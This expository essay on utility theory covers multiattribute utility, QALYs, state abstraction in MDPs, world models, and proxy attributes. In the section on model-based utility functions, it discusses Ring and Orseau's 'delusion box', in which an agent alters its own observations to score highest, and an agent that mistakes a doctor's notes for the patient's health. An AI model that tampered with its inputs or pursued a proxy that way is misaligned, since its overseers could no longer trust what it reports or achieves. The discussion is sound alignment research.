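A gamble with an even chance of both components at their best levels or both at their worst is worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. A gamble that puts one component at its best level and the other at its worst, with an even chance of either arrangement, is worth (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4. She should choose the first gamble. An additive function would wrongly give both gambles the same value, whatever its weights. For example, if we scaled her weights up to 0.625 and 0.375 so that they summed to 1, both gambles would score 0.5.

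Economists call attributes like these complements, because each is worth more when the other is at a high level. If her weights were 0.8 and 0.6 instead, K would be −5/6 and the attributes would be substitutes. The first gamble would still be worth 0.5, but the second would be worth 0.7.

The additive function's error here is about risk. The logarithm of 1 + Ku is a sum with one term for each attribute, so a person with a multiplicative utility function can still rank sure outcomes by adding scores. A scoring system that has always ranked sure outcomes correctly can therefore fail when the outcomes are uncertain.

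### Ten attributes of a company

*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) shows how an analyst obtains these numbers in practice, through Keeney's work for Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an American engineering firm. The firm's planning committee had already listed its objectives in 1972 and given each a weight, but it chose the weights without considering the range of each attribute. This is a serious mistake, because an attribute's weight measures the value of moving from its worst level to its best, not its importance in general. If the highest salary on offer to the job-seeker were $45,000 instead of $100,000, salary should get a much smaller weight, however much she cares about money.

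Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the firm's affiliates, reduced the list to ten attributes, including retained earnings, growth in the retirement plan and formal training. They measured training by the number of degrees per member of professional staff, which is only a proxy. Nair then answered questions about his own preferences.

He first considered the attributes one at a time. Retained earnings ranged from 0% to 8% of the firm's fees. He was indifferent between a certain 2% and an even chance of 0% or 8%, so 2% had a utility of 0.5. He was also indifferent between a certain 4% and an even chance of 2% or 8%, so 4% had a utility of 0.75. As a check, Keeney asked him to compare a certain 4% with a 0.75 chance of 8% and otherwise 0%, and he was again indifferent.

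To set the relative weights, Nair then judged that retained earnings of 3% with the retirement plan at its worst level were as good as no retained earnings with the plan at its best level. Since retained earnings of 3% had a utility of 0.66, the retirement plan's weight was 0.66 times that of retained earnings.

Keeney found the last question the hardest to answer. Nair had to choose between a certain outcome, with retained earnings at their best level and the other nine attributes at their worst, and a gamble that would put all ten attributes at their best levels or all ten at their worst. He was indifferent when the chance of getting the best levels was 0.67, so retained earnings had a weight of 0.67.

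The ten weights summed to 4.505, far above the 1 that an additive function requires, and K was close to its lower limit of −1. Keeney called this a high level of complementarity, but Abdellaoui and Gonzales would call attributes with a negative K substitutes, which fits the committee's explanation better. Its members felt that a firm with high retained earnings could use them to take care of everything else. When K is near −1, the attributes work rather like backup systems, since a high level of one can largely make up for low levels of the others. If Keeney had made the function additive by dividing every weight by 4.505, the best level of retained earnings alone would have scored 0.15 instead of 0.67.

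It is less clear how much to trust such numbers. Nair's answer of 0.67 assumed that the attributes were averages over three years. For a single year he gave 0.75, because the firm could survive one bad year and make up for it in the next. The way an analyst asks the questions can also matter. According to Abdellaoui and Gonzales, experiments since the 1980s have found that people appear more averse to risk when the questions use higher probabilities, although under expected utility theory the choice of probabilities should make no difference. Woodward-Clyde used the function to help its managers discuss their disagreements, and Keeney did not expect the board to follow it blindly.

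A better test is to compare a person's function with choices that person makes separately. In his survey, Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem of twenty US Air Force pilots, who judged how safe it was to land with various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers built a multilinear function for each pilot, then asked him to choose one situation from each of forty pairs. They considered the match between the functions and the choices satisfactory. The pilots were experienced and the three attributes were familiar to them, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would work for ten attributes of a company's future.

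### When independence fails in places

At one point Woodward-Clyde considered splitting pay into three attributes, one each for senior principals, junior principals and associates, and candidates for associate. Preferential independence failed because the retained earnings it seemed fair to give up for the candidates' rises depended on what the other two groups were getting. If those groups were getting large rises, it seemed fair to give up more to bring the candidates' rises up to a similar level, but not if they were getting small ones. Keeney and Nair returned to a single attribute for everyone's pay and relied on the committee members to consider fairness when judging it. Merging attributes in this way restores independence, but the difficult comparison is then made within a single judgement, where nobody can inspect it.

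The analyst can also assume independence only for the attributes where it holds. Suppose salary and holidays are each utility independent of everything else, but the journey to work is not, perhaps because a well-paid person can make a long journey more comfortable. Nahas shows that the analyst then needs one curve for salary, one for holidays, and four for the journey, one for each combination of high or low salary with long or short holidays. With five levels per attribute, this takes 24 judgements instead of the 123 in a full table.

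Generalised additive independence, which the computer scientists Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove set out in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (1995), allows attributes to interact within small groups that can overlap. For example, the value of long holidays may depend on salary, because travel costs money, and also on whether the employee can choose her own dates. If salary and choice of dates don't interact directly, her utility function is

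u = f(salary, holidays) + g(holidays, choice of dates).

This form is correct if she is indifferent between any two gambles that match in the probability of each combination of salary and holidays, and of each combination of holidays and dates. To test this, the analyst can fix the holidays at six weeks and offer her the earlier pair of gambles, with choice of dates in place of holidays, then repeat the test with the holidays fixed at two weeks. She should be indifferent both times. If ten attributes with five levels each formed a chain, in which each interacted only with its neighbours, nine tables of 25 entries could describe her preferences. Filling them in is more work than making the 40 judgements of the multiplicative form, but the interactions can differ from pair to pair, whereas the multiplicative form uses a single K for all of them.

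Some people can't give reliable numbers but can still say which of two things they prefer. *CP-nets* (Boutilier et al., 2004) presents a method for them. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a diagram with an arrow from one attribute to another wherever the first affects preferences over the second. Suppose the job-seeker prefers the city to the country, and long holidays to short ones, other things being equal. In the city she would rather have a travel pass than a company car, and in the country she would rather have the car. The diagram has one arrow, from location to transport. To find her ideal job, we choose the best level of each attribute, settling location before transport, which gives a city job with a travel pass and long holidays.

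Orderings alone can't settle some comparisons. Her statements don't determine whether a city job with a pass and short holidays is better than a city job with a car and long holidays, because that depends on how much she cares about each difference. She also can't use a CP-net to decide whether to accept a 60% chance of her ideal job over a guaranteed second-best, since an ordering doesn't show how much better one job is than another.

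### Quality-adjusted life years

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a multiattribute utility function that health economists use to compare treatments. It combines length of life with health. If a person spends t₁ years in a state of health with quality q₁, then t₂ years in a state with quality q₂, and so on, the total is

QALYs = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ.

Full health has a quality of 1 and being dead has a quality of 0. Ten years at a quality of 0.6 count as 6 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and seven years at 0.9 count as 6.3. A treatment that leads to the second result therefore scores higher, even though the patient dies three years sooner.

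The time trade-off is one way to measure quality. If a person considers ten years with constant back pain exactly as good as eight years in full health, they rate the quality of life with that pain at 0.8.

Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for QALYs to represent them when her health stays constant. Length of life and health must each be utility independent of the other. For example, the certain number of years she considers as good as an even chance of 5 or 25 should be the same whether she is in full health or has constant back pain. She must also be willing to give up the same fraction of her remaining years for better health however long she has to live, which is called constant proportional trade-off. If she would give up 2 years out of 10 to be rid of the pain, she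 should give up 8 out of 40.

Under these two conditions, the utility of t years at quality q is (q × t)ʳ, where r reflects her attitude to risk. The quantities multiply because health makes no difference to someone with no time left to live. The QALY formula sets r to 1, which requires a third condition, risk neutrality. This means she must value 15 healthy years for certain exactly as much as an even chance of 5 or 25.

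A decision can change when the third condition fails. For example, a patient might have to choose between 8 healthy years for certain and an operation that gives an even chance of 20 healthy years or immediate death. The operation is worth 10 QALYs on average, so it scores higher. But if the patient's r is 0.5, the operation has a utility of 0.5 × √20 = 2.24 and the certain 8 years have a utility of √8 = 2.83, so she should refuse the operation.

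If health changes over time, adding up the values of the years requires additive independence between them. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of two good years or two bad years, and another gives an even chance of a good year then a bad one or a bad year then a good one. A person must value the two gambles equally. People who dread a decline, or who find a second bad year harder to bear than the first, don't meet this condition.

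The evidence on whether people meet the conditions is mixed. Miyamoto and Eraker (1988), in *A Multiplicative Model of the Utility of Survival Duration and Health Quality*, asked hospital patients about gambles on survival in good and poor health, and the patients' answers mostly supported utility independence. Constant proportional trade-off had less support in *Speech and Survival*, in which McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers about cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered a better chance of survival but would take away their normal voice. The volunteers would give up some of a long life to keep their speech, but hardly any would give up any time if they expected to live five years or less. Sutherland and colleagues (1982), in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, found that some people would accept a severely impaired state for a limited period but would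 rather die than stay in it longer. For them, extra years in that state are good at first and then bad, which no single value of q can represent.

These studies were small and asked about hypothetical choices. Health services also use QALYs to compare treatments for large groups, so individual differences may partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction won't. Suppose surgery gives 3 years of life without normal speech, at a quality weight of 0.8, and radiotherapy gives 2.5 years with a normal voice. Radiotherapy scores higher, at 2.5 QALYs to 2.4, yet most people who answered as McNeil's volunteers did would choose surgery.

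### Values that resist a common scale

All these methods assume that the person can compare any two outcomes, a property theorists call completeness. Abdellaoui and Gonzales note that a utility function can't exist without it, because any two real numbers can be compared. They give the example of a diner who can't say whether she prefers duck to apple pie, because one is a main course and the other a dessert.

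Some philosophers think the problem is much more fundamental than menus. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in music and one in law, and judges neither to be better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. For many people it would not. In that case, neither career is better and the two are not equal, a relation that no pair of numbers can represent. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability, the absence of a common measure of value.

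The usual reply is that people have to choose anyway, and their choices imply trade-offs even if they don't state them. Leaving an attribute out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Refusing to state a trade-off can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a transport department spends $10 million on a crossing that saves one life, and rejects five $2 million crossings that would each save one life. It could have saved four more people for the same money, and would have seen the mistake if it had used a fixed value for saving a life.

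This is a good argument for being consistent across many similar decisions, but it doesn't show that the values were comparable all along. If someone chooses law over music by tossing a coin, we can't infer from her choice how much music is worth to her.

A person can use a utility function without settling on exact weights. Suppose she uses an additive function to compare three jobs with the following scores for salary and holidays, and is sure only that the weight on salary should be between 0.4 and 0.7.

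| Job | Salary score | Holiday score | Utility if salary's weight is 0.4 | Utility if salary's weight is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.475 |

She can reject job C, even though it pays more than job B, because B has a higher utility at every weight in her range. Job A is better than B if salary's weight is above about 0.56 and worse if it is below. If she has no reason to think the weight should be above or below 0.56, she can't use the calculation to choose between A and B.

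## Which details of the world can a model leave out?

For a single choice, a model can summarize a group of outcomes with one number, their average utility. But most plans involve many choices, and each one changes the situation for the next. A model for planning therefore has to predict as well as describe, and a detail that doesn't affect today's outcome may matter next week.

### Markov decision processes

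The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each action in each state, which measures how good that step is in itself. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, so the description of a state must include anything in the past that still affects the future. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 received one step later is worth 0.9 now.

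A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a state is the expected total of all discounted rewards from then on if the person follows the best policy. The value of taking an action in a state, usually written Q, is

Q(state, action) = reward + γ × (expected value of the next state),

and the best policy always takes the action with the highest Q.

Suppose a commuter has a bicycle whose chain is either sound or worn. Each day she can ride it, for a reward of 1, or have it serviced, for a reward of 0. For simplicity, assume that a sound chain lasts forever, a worn chain ruins the bicycle at the end of the next ride, and a service makes a worn chain sound. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a sound bicycle is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A worn one is worth 1 if she rides it and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if she has it serviced first, so she should service it.

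Today's ride is equally good on either chain, so she might merge the two states into one called "rideable". If she gives them equal weight, riding brings a reward of 1 and an even chance that the bicycle will be rideable tomorrow. The value V of "rideable" then satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, so V = 1.82, while a service is worth only 0.9 × 1.82 = 1.64. So she will ride whatever state the chain is in, and if it is worn she will get 1 instead of 9. She has today's reward right, but she treats every day as a new even chance of a breakdown, when the chain is either safe for ever or about to snap.

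### What can be merged without loss

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) identifies five conditions under which people had proposed merging states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each condition preserves.

The strictest condition for merging states is that they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each group of states. For example, a commuter having a red bicycle and her having a blue one with an equally sound chain meet this condition if colour has no effect. The merged model still correctly predicts which groups she will pass through and what rewards she will collect, whatever policy she follows.

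A looser condition is that each action has the same value in all the merged states, assuming the person follows the best policy afterwards. (An intermediate version requires the values to match under every policy.) *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of someone walking down a wide hallway, divided into squares, to an exit at the far end. Suppose we merge the squares in only one row. The model can't predict which square she will step into next, because it doesn't record which column she is in. But all the squares in the next row are equally far from the exit, so merging doesn't make her route any longer.

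An even looser condition requires merged states to share only their best action and its value. Suppose the commuter can either ride her bicycle, which is worth 10 whatever its colour, or sell it, which is worth 6 if it is red and 3 if it is blue. If her model merges the two colours, it values a sale at the average, 4.5, which is wrong for both. The error is harmless because any average of numbers below 10 is also below 10, so she will still ride.

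The loosest condition is that the merged states have the same best action, even if its value differs. Suppose she is in a shop that sells a sound bicycle worth 10, a bus pass worth 7, and a rusty bicycle worth 1 because it is beyond repair and will fall apart after one ride. Once she owns either bicycle, her best action is to ride it, so this condition lets her merge them. But the merged bicycle is worth only 1.82, by the same calculation as before, so she buys the bus pass instead of the sound bicycle.

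The table shows whether a person can still find the best policy, either by planning with the merged model or by Q-learning, in which a program estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

| What the merged states share | Planning finds the best policy | Q-learning finds the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each group | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
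| Value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | Not always | Not always |

The estimates may not settle in the fourth case because the apparent value of selling a bicycle depends on which colours the program has tried to sell. In the last case, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists the loss of value as zero, but only in the sense that the merged model can still express the best policy. The commuter could follow the rule "buy the sound bicycle, then ride it", but she can't discover it by planning with the merged model because both purchases lead to the same state in that model.

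Looser conditions for merging states allow much smaller models. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid in which each state includes a position, a colour and a counter. Changing the counter always carries the same penalty, while the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. Neither change is ever worth making. If the colour and the counter each have 100 settings, there are 10,000 states for every position. Merging states with the same action values removes the counter and leaves 100 states per position. Merging states with the same best action and the same value for that action also removes the colour, leaving one. Merging by best action alone removes one of the position's two coordinates as well, and planning with the resulting model produces a worse policy.

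To know which states have the same action values, someone usually has to solve the full problem first, and then has little need for a smaller model. Savage had a similar difficulty with the grand world. Walsh and colleagues propose doing this work once and reusing it. Their method solves several sample problems, keeps any variable that matters in at least one of them, and ignores the rest in new problems of the same kind. They acknowledge that the method may drop a variable that matters if there are too few samples or the new problem is unusual.

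### How small errors grow

Two real situations are rarely identical, so exact merging often removes very little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied what happens when the merged states are only similar. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of each action differs by at most ε between any two merged states. Someone who follows the best policy of the merged model then loses at most

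2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy of the full one.

The proof has three steps. First, the merged model averages over each group, so its value for an action can be off by up to ε. It also uses these averages for every later step, and the discounted errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Second, the model's value may be too high for one action and too low for another by this amount, so the action it ranks highest can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Third, the person can make a mistake of this size at every step, so the discounted mistakes add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

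The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the person, and it is also the highest total value she could possibly get. With ε fixed at 0.01, the guarantee weakens quickly as she looks further ahead:

| γ | Highest possible value | Largest possible loss if ε = 0.01 | ε at which the bound becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 (more than there is to lose) | 0.005 |

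Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 makes the bound a hundred times larger in absolute terms and ten times larger as a share of everything she could gain.

It is often easier to check that two states have similar rewards and lead to similar places than to compare their action values. But the guarantee for merging on that basis is far weaker, because small errors in many probabilities can add up. With S states in the full model, the bound is

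2ε × (1 + γ(S − 1)) / (1 − γ)³.

For 100 states and a γ of 0.95, it is useless unless ε is below about 0.000013.

These bounds describe the worst case, and Abel and colleagues found much smaller losses when they merged states by action values in five small simulated problems with γ set to 0.95. In one problem, with 626 states, a taxi driver has to take passengers to their destinations. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, the merged model had fewer states and the policy lost no value, although the bound at 0.02 allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Just above 0.025, performance collapsed. The researchers attributed this to the driver earning nothing without completing the task, so that losing one essential distinction can lose the whole reward. Performance declined gradually in a random problem with 100 states, where many policies were nearly as good as the best.

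The researchers solved each problem before simplifying it, so these results show what merging can achieve when someone already knows the correct action values. A person or program might not find equally good groups without solving the problem first.

### How people simplify a maze

People seem to be able to leave out details before they have solved a problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested a precise account of how they choose. They call a simplified version of a task a construal, and define its value as

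value of a construal = usefulness of the plan it leads to − number of details it includes.

The person makes the plan in the simplified task but carries it out in the real one. In the researchers' example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across a living room and ignores the couch. The plan works in their head, but they back into the couch when they carry it out.

In the experiments, participants moved a dot through an on-screen maze to reach a goal. Each maze in the first experiment had seven obstacles, and every step reduced utility by 1. The formula also subtracts 1 for each obstacle included, so an obstacle is worth including if ignoring it would add three steps to the journey. An obstacle in a corner that no sensible route approaches isn't worth including, because including it saves no steps. To make their predictions, the researchers calculated the best plan for every possible subset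 of obstacles and tested each plan in the full maze.

In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes. After each maze, they used an eight-point scale to rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more likely to report noticing the obstacles that, according to the formula, they should include.

To test whether people simply remembered whatever they passed, the researchers designed more mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. In one experiment, 78 people saw two obstacles after finishing a maze and had to say which one had been in it. The formula predicted how accurate they were and how confident they felt. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to look at obstacles that the formula included, and looked at them for longer.

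Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group of 88 people looked at them as patterns while doing an unrelated task, and another of 80 followed "breadcrumbs" along a route an earlier participant had taken. The formula still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers allowed for what these groups remembered. The researchers also compared the formula with ten other explanations, including distance from the route and the possibility that people notice obstacles as a side effect of searching for a path. For each of the nine measures, removing the formula from the combined statistical model caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy.

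This is good evidence that people attend to what their plans depend on, but weaker evidence that they strike the best possible balance, as the researchers claim, because several other factors also predicted what people remembered. Ho and colleagues also do not explain how people find a good construal. Someone who used the researchers' procedure with seven obstacles would have to plan once for each of the 2⁷ = 128 subsets, although the purpose of a construal is to avoid the effort of planning once with all seven.

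Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a procedure that takes less computation. A person starts to imagine how events will unfold, and the imagined events guide where they look. If they see an object that could affect what happens next, they add it to their mental model and continue imagining, so they never need to compare whole construals. The researchers' computer version made useful predictions while including only a small subset of the objects.

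### Learned world models

Computer programs can also learn which details to keep. MuZero, a program that Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, plays Go and chess by planning with a learned model that predicts only rewards, the values of positions and which moves are promising. Its training does not require the model to reproduce the board. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from video to predict a compressed description of the missing parts of a scene instead of every pixel. Its developers used a version of it to plan the movements of a robot arm. V-JEPA 2's kind of training favours predictable details, which may not be the details that matter for a decision. For example, a compressed description can easily leave out a small crack in a glass, but the crack matters when a robot is about to pick up the glass.

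*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, argues that a model for decision-making doesn't always have to predict the next physical state. For a program about to run a command, the model has to predict what the command will return and whether it is safe, but not what the screen will look like afterwards. The survey calls such a model a "world proxy", a stand-in for the environment rather than for a value. It should let the program try out risky or irreversible actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, before taking them. The survey proposes this design but doesn't test it, and warns that a model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence can be worse than no model.

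A model that includes only the details relevant to one set of decisions may be useless for another. The commuter could ignore the colour of her bicycle because riding it was worth more to her than selling it. If she moves abroad and has to sell it, colour is one of the few details that matter.

### When the model no longer contains what was valued

So far we have taken the rewards as fixed and asked which states to merge. But people also describe what they want in terms of their models. A doctor wants a patient to be healthy, and "healthy" is a variable that the doctor infers from observations.

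*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes an artificial agent that first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard was responding to an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about agents whose utility depends only on what they observe. If such an agent had a device that could alter what it observes, which Ring and Orseau call a delusion box, it would use the device to show itself whatever scores highest.

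In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of a true-or-false variable. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then set at random. An agent that watches the variable guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If the agent uses the delusion box, it can no longer see the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it has a reason to keep observing accurately. Hibbard acknowledged that his evidence consists of examples, not a general proof. The reason to observe also depends on the environment being partly unpredictable, because an agent with a perfect model of a fully predictable world could stop looking.

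The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the designer can't name the model's variables directly. Hibbard's solution is to write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and have the agent search its model for something that matches. If there is no match, or several, Hibbard wrote, the agent may fail or may keep learning to try to find one. He expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work.

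A goal that fits one model may not fit the model that replaces it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is no longer well defined after it adopts a better model. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. People once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. When that theory was replaced, someone who wanted plenty of caloric in the house could switch fairly easily to wanting a high temperature. Physicians also used to aim for a balance of four humours, including black bile, but modern physiology has no variable that behaves as black bile was supposed to.

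De Blanc's suggestion was to look for a mapping between the two models that makes their behaviour correspond as closely as possible, and to carry the old utilities across it. If φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o, the new utility is

U_new(s) = the sum, over all old states o, of φ(o | s) × U_old(o).

Suppose the old model had two states, "warm" with a utility of 1 and "cold" with a utility of 0, and the new one uses temperatures. If 15°C has a 0.3 probability of corresponding to "warm", its utility is 0.3. Translating utilities is easy when the old model simply grouped the new model's states, because each new state then belongs to exactly one old group. It is much harder when the old model was mistaken about what exists, as with the humours, because even the closest mapping may be poor.

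An accurate mapping can also preserve too much, because it gives the same utility to all the new states that correspond to one old state, even if the person would care about the difference once she could see it. A government that had always valued "employed" at 7 would value good and bad jobs equally at 7, even after its new model began to distinguish them. De Blanc's method translates an old utility function, but it is not a way to decide what to value in light of a better model.

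John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a similar difficulty that arises between two models at the same time. He argues that human values depend on latent variables in a person's own simplified model of the world, which people infer rather than observe, such as whether a friend is happy. Anyone else, or any machine, acting on that person's values has to work out which variables in their own model, if any, correspond to the person's. More accurate predictions don't solve this. A program could predict everything the friend will say and do without having a single variable for happiness, and several quantities in its model might fit the person's use of the word equally well.

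In later work, Wentworth has pursued the idea that the problem may be smaller than it looks because the structure of the world makes some simplifications more useful than others. Anyone who learns to predict a forest will probably end up with a variable for trees, since knowing where the trees are helps with many other predictions. If most good models share such variables, people can refer to them without knowing how another model works inside. Such agreement is more plausible for trees and temperatures than for fairness or dignity, which people with similar knowledge of the world understand differently.

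Another response is for the agent to keep checking the match between its goal and its model. Hibbard suggested that people do this when they keep learning about the world and revise what their goals refer to. An agent that finds no match for "John Smith is healthy" could stop and ask its designers what they meant, but it would have no such warning if it found the wrong match. For example, if its model contains a variable for what John Smith's doctor writes in his notes, that variable might fit every example of health the agent has seen.

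## What makes a measurable variable a good stand-in for a value?

Nobody can read a patient's health directly, so a doctor's notes, which anyone can read, can be a sensible proxy for it. A good proxy is closely connected to what people care about, and remains so whichever of the available actions they choose.

### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

Suppose a city wants to reduce the harm that traffic does to its residents. Decision analysts would sort the possible measures of this harm into three kinds. A natural attribute measures the objective directly, in a unit everyone understands, such as deaths per year. If no such unit exists, analysts can create a scale, called a constructed attribute. For example, to record how frightening a street is to cross, the city could define five levels, from "young children cross alone" to "most adults avoid crossing". A proxy attribute measures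 something else related to the objective, such as average car speed.

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting attributes to measure the achievement of objectives*, argue that people usually give too little thought to choosing attributes. They name five properties of a good attribute, which the table applies to the city's problem.

| Property | What it requires | A measure of traffic harm that lacks it |
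|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Each level corresponds to a clear result | The number of "dangerous" junctions, if nobody has defined "dangerous" |
| Comprehensive | The levels cover all the results that matter to the objective | Deaths, which leave out people who survive with serious injuries |
| Direct | The levels describe the objective itself | Average speed |
| Operational | Someone can obtain the figures and use them to make trade-offs | Years of healthy life lost, if hospitals don't follow up the injured |
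| Understandable | The people deciding know what a level means | The logarithm of the predicted injury rate |

Every proxy is indirect by definition. People accept this because the direct measure is often not operational. If the city lowers a speed limit in March, it can measure speeds in April, but on a street with one death every ten years it would need decades to find out whether fewer people were dying. A constructed scale is sometimes a better compromise. Five rough levels of what the city cares about may be more useful than a speed measured to a tenth of a mile per hour, because speed isn't what the city ultimately cares about.

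### How much is a reading worth?

Let x be the thing a person cares about, u(x) the utility she gives it, and m the reading on her proxy. The reading leaves her uncertain about x, so it covers a group of possible states. Like any other group, it should get the weighted average of its members' utilities:

V(m) = P(x₁ given m) × u(x₁) + … + P(xₙ given m) × u(xₙ).

The utilities in this formula come from her preferences, but the probabilities come from her beliefs about how the proxy relates to the objective, so her preferences alone are not enough to work out the value of a proxy reading.

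Suppose two officials agree that preventing one case of lung disease is worth $20,000. A filter costing $10 million would cut a factory's emissions by 40 tons. One official believes each ton causes 20 cases, so she expects the filter to prevent 800 cases, worth $16 million, and wants to buy it. Her colleague believes each ton causes 10 cases, so he expects a benefit of only $8 million and votes against it. They have the same values but disagree about what cutting a ton of emissions is worth. A third official who thinks the two figures equally likely should count 15 cases per ton, which makes the expected benefit $12 million, and buy the filter.

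A person's beliefs can also change the shape of her utility function over emissions. If she considers every case of illness equally bad but believes that emissions cause illness only above 60 tons, she will value a cut from 100 tons to 60 and place no value on a further cut to 20. An analyst who asked her only about emissions might wrongly conclude that she had stopped caring about additional cases of illness.

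Replacing the reading with a best estimate of x isn't always enough. Suppose a reading of 60 tons is equally likely to mean 200 cases or 1,000, and the harm grows with the square of the number of cases because the hospitals fill up, so that u = −(cases/100)². The utilities are then −4 and −100, and V is their average, −52. The best estimate is 600 cases, which has a utility of −36, so an official who used it would underestimate the expected harm.

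V(m) also has to work for every act under consideration. If we sort the outcomes of an act by the reading it produces, the act's expected utility is

EU(act) = the sum, over all readings m, of P(m given the act) × E(u(x), given m and the act).

The last term equals V(m) only if the act gives no further information about the utility of x once we know m. Suppose a second factory reaches 60 tons by switching to a fuel with more toxic fumes. A reading of 60 tons then indicates a worse outcome than it did with the filter, so no single value for that reading can be right for both, just as no single score for "employed" could be right for two policies that created different kinds of job.

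### The pollution experiment

Keeney and Raiffa argued in their textbook that stating a utility for a proxy requires such complex inferences that people may be unable to do it consistently. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987), Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues tested this with choices about pollution control.

Each participant made two sets of assessments. In the first, the researchers described outcomes by the cost of controlling pollution and the amount of illness that pollution caused, both of which matter in themselves. In the second, they used cost and the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. A person's answers to the first set, together with the connection between emissions and illness, determine how much weight she should give emissions in the second. Nearly all the participants gave emissions more weight than they should have. The bias was large, and in a simulated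 policy decision it substantially reduced expected utility.

The researchers compared three explanations. In the "best guess" model, a person replaces the reading with her best guess about illness and ignores the uncertainty around it. In the "worst case" model, she assumes the reading means the worst. In the "relative importance" model, she sets the weights by her general attitude to the objectives, without working out how much of one she would give up for a given amount of the other. The results strongly favoured the "relative importance" model.

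An example with invented figures shows how this habit leads to overweighting. Suppose cost ranges from $0 to $20 million, illness ranges from 0 to 1,000 cases, and preventing a case is worth $20,000. Eliminating all the illness is then worth $20 million, so cost and illness should each have a weight of 0.5. Emissions predict illness only roughly, so moving from the highest level of emissions to the lowest reduces the expected number of cases from 700 to 300. That reduction is worth $8 million, so the weight on emissions should be 8/(8 + 20), or about 0.29. But a person who feels that health and money are equally important will still choose 0.5. She would pay up to $20 million for a reduction in emissions worth $8 million, and if she approved a programme that achieved it for $15 million, she would waste $7 million.

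Woodward-Clyde's planning committee made a similar mistake when it chose weights without considering the range of each attribute. This mistake is especially likely with proxies, because a loose connection between the proxy and the value narrows the range of expected results, while the subject still sounds just as important. This would explain why the participants' errors went in the same direction.

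Some of the apparent bias may have been reasonable. A participant who also disliked emissions because they damage forests would have been right to give them extra weight. The finding also comes from a single experiment on a single topic, and people's answers to questions about utility vary with how an analyst asks them. Still, the direction of the error is useful to know because these participants relied on their proxy too much, while people usually worry that a proxy provides too little information.

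### Treating the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers have studied a more extreme version of this error, which they call surrogation. A firm that wants satisfied customers may survey them to measure satisfaction. A manager surrogates if she loses sight of satisfaction and treats the survey score as the goal. Participants in the pollution experiment exaggerated how much a reading mattered, whereas a manager who surrogates no longer considers what the score is evidence of.

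In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (*Lost in translation*, 2012) found that managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic goal. Presumably this is because two measures can conflict, which reminds managers that neither is the goal. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found that managers who had helped select the strategy also surrogated less.

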